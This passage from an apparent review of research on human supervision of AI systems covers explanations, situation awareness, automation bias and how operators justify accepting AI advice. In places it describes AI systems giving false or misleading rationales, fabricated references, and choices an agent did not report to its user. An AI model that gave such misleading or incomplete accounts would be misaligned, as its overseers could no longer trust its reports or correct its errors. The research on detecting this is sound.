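| Answer and a case for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The middle column of percentages is derived from the published accuracy figures. The trace made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. This resembles the uncrewed vehicle experiments, in which fuller displays helped people recognise good advice but not reject bad advice. Only the explanation that argued both sides led people to accept fewer wrong answers, which would make it the better choice where accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. The groups were so small that differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

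### Graphs and text

A different layout might make flawed reasoning easier to spot. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written rationales with graphs of the same content, in which lines connect each claim to the claims that support it or count against it. Each of the 204 participants worked on 15 puzzles, either all verbal logic or all visual patterns. They answered each puzzle, then saw the model's rationale and could change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer.

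On the verbal puzzles, people with graphs were 14 percentage points less likely to follow the model into a wrong answer, and 20 points less likely on the hard ones. On the visual puzzles, however, they were 19 points more likely to reject right answers and 23 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of claims suits a chain of logic but draws people's attention away from the picture they need to inspect.

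A designer who relied on the participants' ratings would have chosen the worse format for both kinds of puzzle. Participants found the graphs less satisfying and more work than text on the verbal puzzles, but more engaging and more helpful on the visual ones.

This experiment tested whether people can check an argument. Because the experiment had the model write rationales for both right and wrong answers, the results don't show whether people can tell how an agent actually reached its decision.

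### How close these measures come to situation awareness

Few of these outcomes are comparable with the SA scores in the earlier experiments.

| Study | Participants' task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge whether a finished result is right | Error detection |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Find and fix a defect in code | Error detection and repair |
| Park and colleagues | Say whether reasoning contains an error | Error detection |
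| Palod and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Accept or reject an answer | Judgement of advice |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answer questions about a finished run | Fact-finding |
| Levy and colleagues | Say which sentence influenced a later one | Understanding of how a model uses its text |

Zhao and colleagues' questions come closest to SA probes because they had checkable answers about what an agent did. But people answered them after the run had ended, with the record in view, so the questions mostly tested whether they could find information and couldn't test whether they could predict what the agent would do next. Error detection measures decisions rather than SA. A person can reject a result because it looks odd, without knowing what the agent did, or follow every step and miss the one wrong number.

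*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) measured comprehension by asking participants about the code they had just submitted. Some participants worked with an agent that wrote the code for them, while others used a chatbot and wrote the code themselves. The agent harmed participants' understanding. Among those who used it, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. However, the questions tested understanding of the finished code, not of the agent as it worked.

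Long and colleagues studied 16 developers as each supervised several coding agents at once, with and without a dashboard that showed what every agent was doing and which ones needed input. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and reported better awareness. Their sense of control and of success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly. The developers only rated their own awareness and did not answer situation awareness probes.

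As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have given situation-awareness probes to people supervising a language-model agent while it worked. A few come close. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) cites research on situation awareness as motivation, but tests whether monitors can find choices that an agent did not report to its user. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) is about ships that use a vision-language model to spot hazards. It draws on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but its debrief includes questions like "Did you understand what the autonomy did?", to which a confident person can mistakenly answer yes. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines language models that narrate another system's behaviour. It assumes that a fluent but false account misleads the operator, and acknowledges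 that it did not test this.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Xu and colleagues could freeze a fleet of drones only because it was simulated, but many software agents can pause during a real task without harm. A log can also record everything they have done. In the aquarium task, a researcher could pause the agent halfway, hide the trace and ask the operator which prices the agent has found so far (level 1), whether the youth price came from the website or is an estimate (level 2), and what the agent will do next (level 3).

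The last question would be the hardest to score, because the agent may continue differently each time it runs from the same point. The researcher could restart the agent 20 times from the pause and compare the operator's prediction with what it did most often.

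## Whether explanations help people give good reasons

An operator who accepts an agent's work may later have to explain that decision to a supervisor, a patient or an investigator. One argument for giving operators explanations is that if they know the system's reasons, they can pass them on.

### The passing-on argument

Ferreira and Monteiro make this case in a position paper, which argues for a view and reports no new data. Their argument has roughly four steps:

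1. In high-stakes work such as medicine and law, people have to justify their decisions to others, whatever technology they use.
2. When an AI system advises them, they still have the final word, and others can hold them accountable for it.
3. The system's output influences the decision or forms part of it.
4. Justifying the decision therefore involves explaining how the system reached its output, and people can't do that unless they have an explanation to pass on.

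On step 4, the paper says only that the explanation "might be part of that justification". This caution is warranted because step 4 doesn't follow from the other three. As *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out, doctors have prescribed aspirin and statins without understanding how they work, and clinical trials justified the practice. An operator could likewise justify an action by citing the system's record, without an explanation of its reasoning.

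A system's track record has limits as a defence, though. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that evidence of overall performance can justify a decision-making system but can't settle who is to blame for a particular decision. If a system is right 95% of the time, an operator has a good reason to rely on it in general, but that record doesn't help her recognise the 5% of cases where it is wrong, which are the ones investigators ask about.

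Ferreira and Monteiro's own example supports a weaker conclusion than step 4. In it, a system marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray, and a physician who already suspects a condition uses the marked image to justify the next step in treatment. The evidence she shares is about the patient, and a colleague can inspect it without knowing how the software found it.

Ferreira and Monteiro insist that an explanation must suit the person receiving it, but the physician who receives it from the system then has to give it to a second audience, such as a patient or a superior. They list the people affected by decisions as a group to study, but had not yet done research on them.

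In the interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 9 of 20 clinicians said a rationale would make them more confident in a recommendation, and felt it could help them discuss the decision with the patient. But in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open the explanation only when the system's risk rating differed from their own impression. Skipping the explanation otherwise saves time, since a clinician who agrees with the system already has their own reasons, but they won't notice when the system has reached the same answer from bad data.

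People can't pass on an explanation they haven't read. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. They hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed it. The AI's prediction in that case matched everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to keep reading. An operator who reads explanations the same way could report that the system's prediction matched hers but couldn't explain why.

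### What people said when researchers asked

A few experiments have recorded the reasons people give when they work with an AI system. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, had seven health professionals assign simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. There were too few beds, and untreated patients got worse. The professionals thought aloud as they worked, and the experimenter prompted them to explain what they were doing and why.

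In one round, an agent gave advice with explanations. Many of the professionals took disagreement with the agent as a sign to change their decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", and another said he could ignore the agent's explanations because it represented other doctors.

This reason was false, because the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten people who were not medical experts. The study was designed around an imagined agent that had learned from doctors, and the professionals may have got this idea from their instructions, so they weren't necessarily careless. But the example shows how a person can defer to a system for a reason that sounds respectable but has no basis.

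Under time pressure, most of the professionals hardly used the explanations, and one said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. They still rated them as neutral to useful afterwards.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) later used a similar triage task with 21 people from outside medicine. They showed participants four of their own earlier decisions and asked how content they were with each. They did not ask for reasons, though they could easily have done so then.

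In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people combine explanations with what they already believe. (This is a different team from the one that developed the SAT model.) They recorded 26 people thinking aloud as they guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what job a short biography described. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases each person saw. Its explanations either highlighted the features that had influenced its prediction or showed two similar past cases with their true answers.

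People overrode the AI when they had a strong feeling about the answer, when they disagreed with the importance it gave a feature, or when they suspected it handled that kind of case badly. One participant rejected a prediction about a truck driver because drivers who haul private goods are well paid. This is a good reason to give a reviewer, who could look up the wages. Another participant, who knew little about the occupation, examined the explanation for a long time, found nothing unbelievable in it, and deferred to the AI.

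A third participant saw the AI highlight medical words in a biography and predict "professor". The participant decided the person "could be medical professor" and accepted the prediction. The explanation hadn't given that reason; the participant made it up to reconcile the prediction with the highlights. This is how people come to rationalise on a system's behalf, whether or not their guess is right.

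People relied more on wrong predictions when they saw highlighted features, and less when they saw similar past cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the past cases let people form their own view first, whereas the highlights immediately drew their attention to what the AI had used. The researchers coded each decision without knowing whether it was correct. They classified the kinds of reasoning people used, but did not score whether the reasons were true.

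### Reasons for taking a decision back

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested whether different explanations led people to give different reasons. The 72 participants supervised agents searching a burning building for victims. An agent predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones itself and assigned the rest to the participant, who could also take over any decision the agent had kept.

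All participants saw the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. One group also saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and another saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences overrode the agent's allocations more often than the other two groups. The researchers interviewed 22 participants after both tasks and counted the reasons they gave for taking decisions back from the agent.

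| Added explanation | Task performance and safety | The agent's abilities and values | Human control and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | None reported |
| Feature contributions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible consequences | None reported | 5 | 5 |

Only people who had received an added explanation mentioned responsibility. Explanations may encourage people to think of themselves as answerable, but the counts are tiny. Feature contributions led to nearly as many mentions of responsibility as consequences did, but only consequences changed how often people intervened, so the reasons people gave don't correspond closely to the decisions they made.

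The interviews came at the end of a session of about an hour, so participants could easily have rationalised their earlier decisions. Each participant worked with two agents, one that handed over 71% of decisions and one that handed over 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed the difference. Those who missed it could still give a fluent account of when an agent should defer to a human.

Verhagen and colleagues also combined control, SA probes, behaviour and felt responsibility into one score for meaningful human control, which roughly means that a person can direct the system and answer for it. The explanations had no significant overall effect on that score. Verhagen's thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), includes asking people for their reasons in its method for evaluating such control. The next step would be to check those reasons against the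 simulator's log, which already records the fires, the victims and every allocation.

### Whether having to justify improves scrutiny

Expecting to give reasons may also make an operator examine the system's advice more carefully, whatever the display explains. Psychologists tested versions of this idea in the 1990s, when the worry was automation bias, the tendency to use an automated cue instead of checking.

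In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. These students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and 23% followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events.

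The aid still raised the number of correct responses overall, from about 84 to 89 out of 100. But a student who followed the aid when it contradicted a gauge she knew was accurate had no good reason to give if asked.

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried to reduce automation bias by making people accountable. Research on this approach has had mixed results. According to a thesis by Wilkins, experiments published in 2000 (by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) and 2017 found that accountability improved performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held airline pilots accountable in simulated flights, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

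Professional pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so a researcher's request may add little, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. If that explains the difference, accountability experiments with students will overstate the treatment's effect on working operators.

Accountability can also distort decisions. *Do the Right Thing* describes how managers who must justify themselves may favour whichever decision method their group approves of. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* warns that a person may discard an AI's better solution for a worse one that is easier to defend. On a ship, an operator who expects an inquiry might reject an unusual but safe manoeuvre because nobody would question the usual one.

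### Eight suggestions and a reason for each

The best recent test is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), in which students in a university course each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound. The others cited a made-up or misapplied theory with invented references, recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or gave the wrong structure for a proposal.

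In the main comparison, 129 students were randomly assigned to two groups. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other also had to write a brief reason each time.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only (65 students) | 81% | 65% | 31% |
| Decision and reason (64 students) | 86% | 41% | 16% |

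Writing reasons reduced students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but not significantly. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the group averages, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. The students became better at rejecting bad advice, which is what supervisors of an unreliable system most need, whereas people with fuller displays in most of the uncrewed vehicle experiments did not.

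Making separate decisions did not have this effect. In a third group, students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did. About the same share accepted them all among students who had to click on each suggestion.

Requiring students to give reasons also took time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without the requirement and five minutes with it, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could have come from the extra time or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. They argue against the hint because students did not reject more of the sound suggestions, but this doesn't rule it out, since a hint could also make people look harder instead of rejecting more.

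These results may not apply to operators, because the participants were students improving their own ungraded drafts, with no emergency developing while they wrote. An operator on a ship that plans in six-minute steps might have 22 seconds to spare, but the professionals in van der Waa's study barely had time to read. Half of the suggestions the students received were flawed, far more than a usable system would produce, and people may stop writing careful reasons when nearly all the advice is good.

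### Better decisions with poor reasons

The written reasons were much weaker than the decisions. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, the most common reason was a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable" or "worth adding". Other students relied on a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always nice. Some repeated the AI's stated benefits, such as better flow, without checking whether the new structure suited a proposal.

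Students who correctly rejected a suggestion often missed what was wrong with it. Only 14 of those who turned down the dubious theory mentioned a factual problem. Twenty-four objected that the theory contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. The same objection would have led them to reject a genuine theory that challenged their position, even though a good proposal should discuss such a theory.

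One researcher did most of the coding and knew which suggestions were flawed, although she reread the answers several times to avoid crediting students with insights they hadn't expressed. Short answers are also hard to judge. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, which could summarise careful thought or none.

Of these experiments, this one came closest to scoring people's reasons, but it did not vary the explanations. Verhagen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues varied the explanations but did not check whether people's reasons were true. The clicks recorded in the swarm study don't measure this either, because people can open a pop-up without giving a reason. There is therefore very little evidence that explanations help people justify their actions.

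### When the explanation is fluent and false

Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line when its software turns it back. The display reads "Returning: gusts above safe limit", and the operator lets it return. That night a cable fails on the stretch the drone never reached. At the review, she says, "There were gusts above the limit, so I let it return." She could give this answer in any of four situations.

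| Actual wind | What made the drone return | Her reason for allowing it | The display's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | The wind reading | True | True |
| Above the limit | A no-fly zone entered on the map by mistake | True | False |
| Below the limit | A faulty wind sensor | False | False about the wind, but points to the right sensor |
| Below the limit | A no-fly zone entered on the map by mistake | False | False |

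In the bottom row, her reason was relevant and on the screen when she acted, but it was false, so it doesn't justify her decision. She may still have a defence if she knew that the display's wind reports had been accurate all season. She can cite that record and the fact that the display was reporting dangerous gusts, since both facts were true and available to her. The defence is much weaker if a weather panel beside her showed a light breeze.

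In the second row, she can justify her decision because the wind was dangerous. If she adds that the software turned the drone back because of the wind, she is wrong, and nothing about the flight will reveal the error. The mistaken no-fly zone stays on the map and will turn back another drone on a calm day.

Even in the top row, she is rationalising if she read the message only when preparing for the review.

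If an operator justifies her actions in the same words every time, a panel rating her persuasiveness would have to give her the same mark every time. Persuasiveness also depends on the listener's existing beliefs. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view. That is reasonable when the doctor can then check the patient, but plausibility alone doesn't show that the explanation is true.

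A true explanation can also sound worse than a false one. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several participants complained that the factors given for the AI's advice did not seem physiologically plausible. Those factors may well have influenced the advice, and if so, the odd explanation was a useful warning. Likewise, an operator who tells reviewers "it turned back because of a map entry I can't make sense of" sounds less competent than one who wrongly blames the wind, but she has told the engineers where to look. If reviewers reward persuasiveness, operators will learn to give convincing explanations even when they are false.

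### Whether a false explanation is still useful to others

One reply is that even a false explanation gives other people something to challenge. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes a patient's right to contest a decision by demanding an adequate explanation, which the ethicists Ploug and Holm call contestability. The same idea can be extended to explanations that turn out to be wrong. A reviewer can do little to test "the system advised it", but she can check "gusts above the safe limit" against the nearest weather station's records. In the bottom two rows, she would find that the wind had been light. The operator's answer would have helped expose the error, even though it didn't justify the operator's action.

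This advantage depends on the explanation being specific and on someone having independent data and the authority to ask for it. It also fails when a false explanation happens to fit the facts, which can keep people from finding the error. In the second row, the weather station data confirm the gusts, so the reviewer is satisfied and nobody looks at the map.

A more demanding kind of explanation would help here. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, requires each decision to come with a record of how the system derived it, the assumptions it rests on, and the conditions that would reverse it. For the drone, the last item might be "would have continued with gusts below 12 metres per second". Engineers could then replay the flight in a simulator with the wind turned down. If the drone still turns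 back, they know to look for causes other than the wind.
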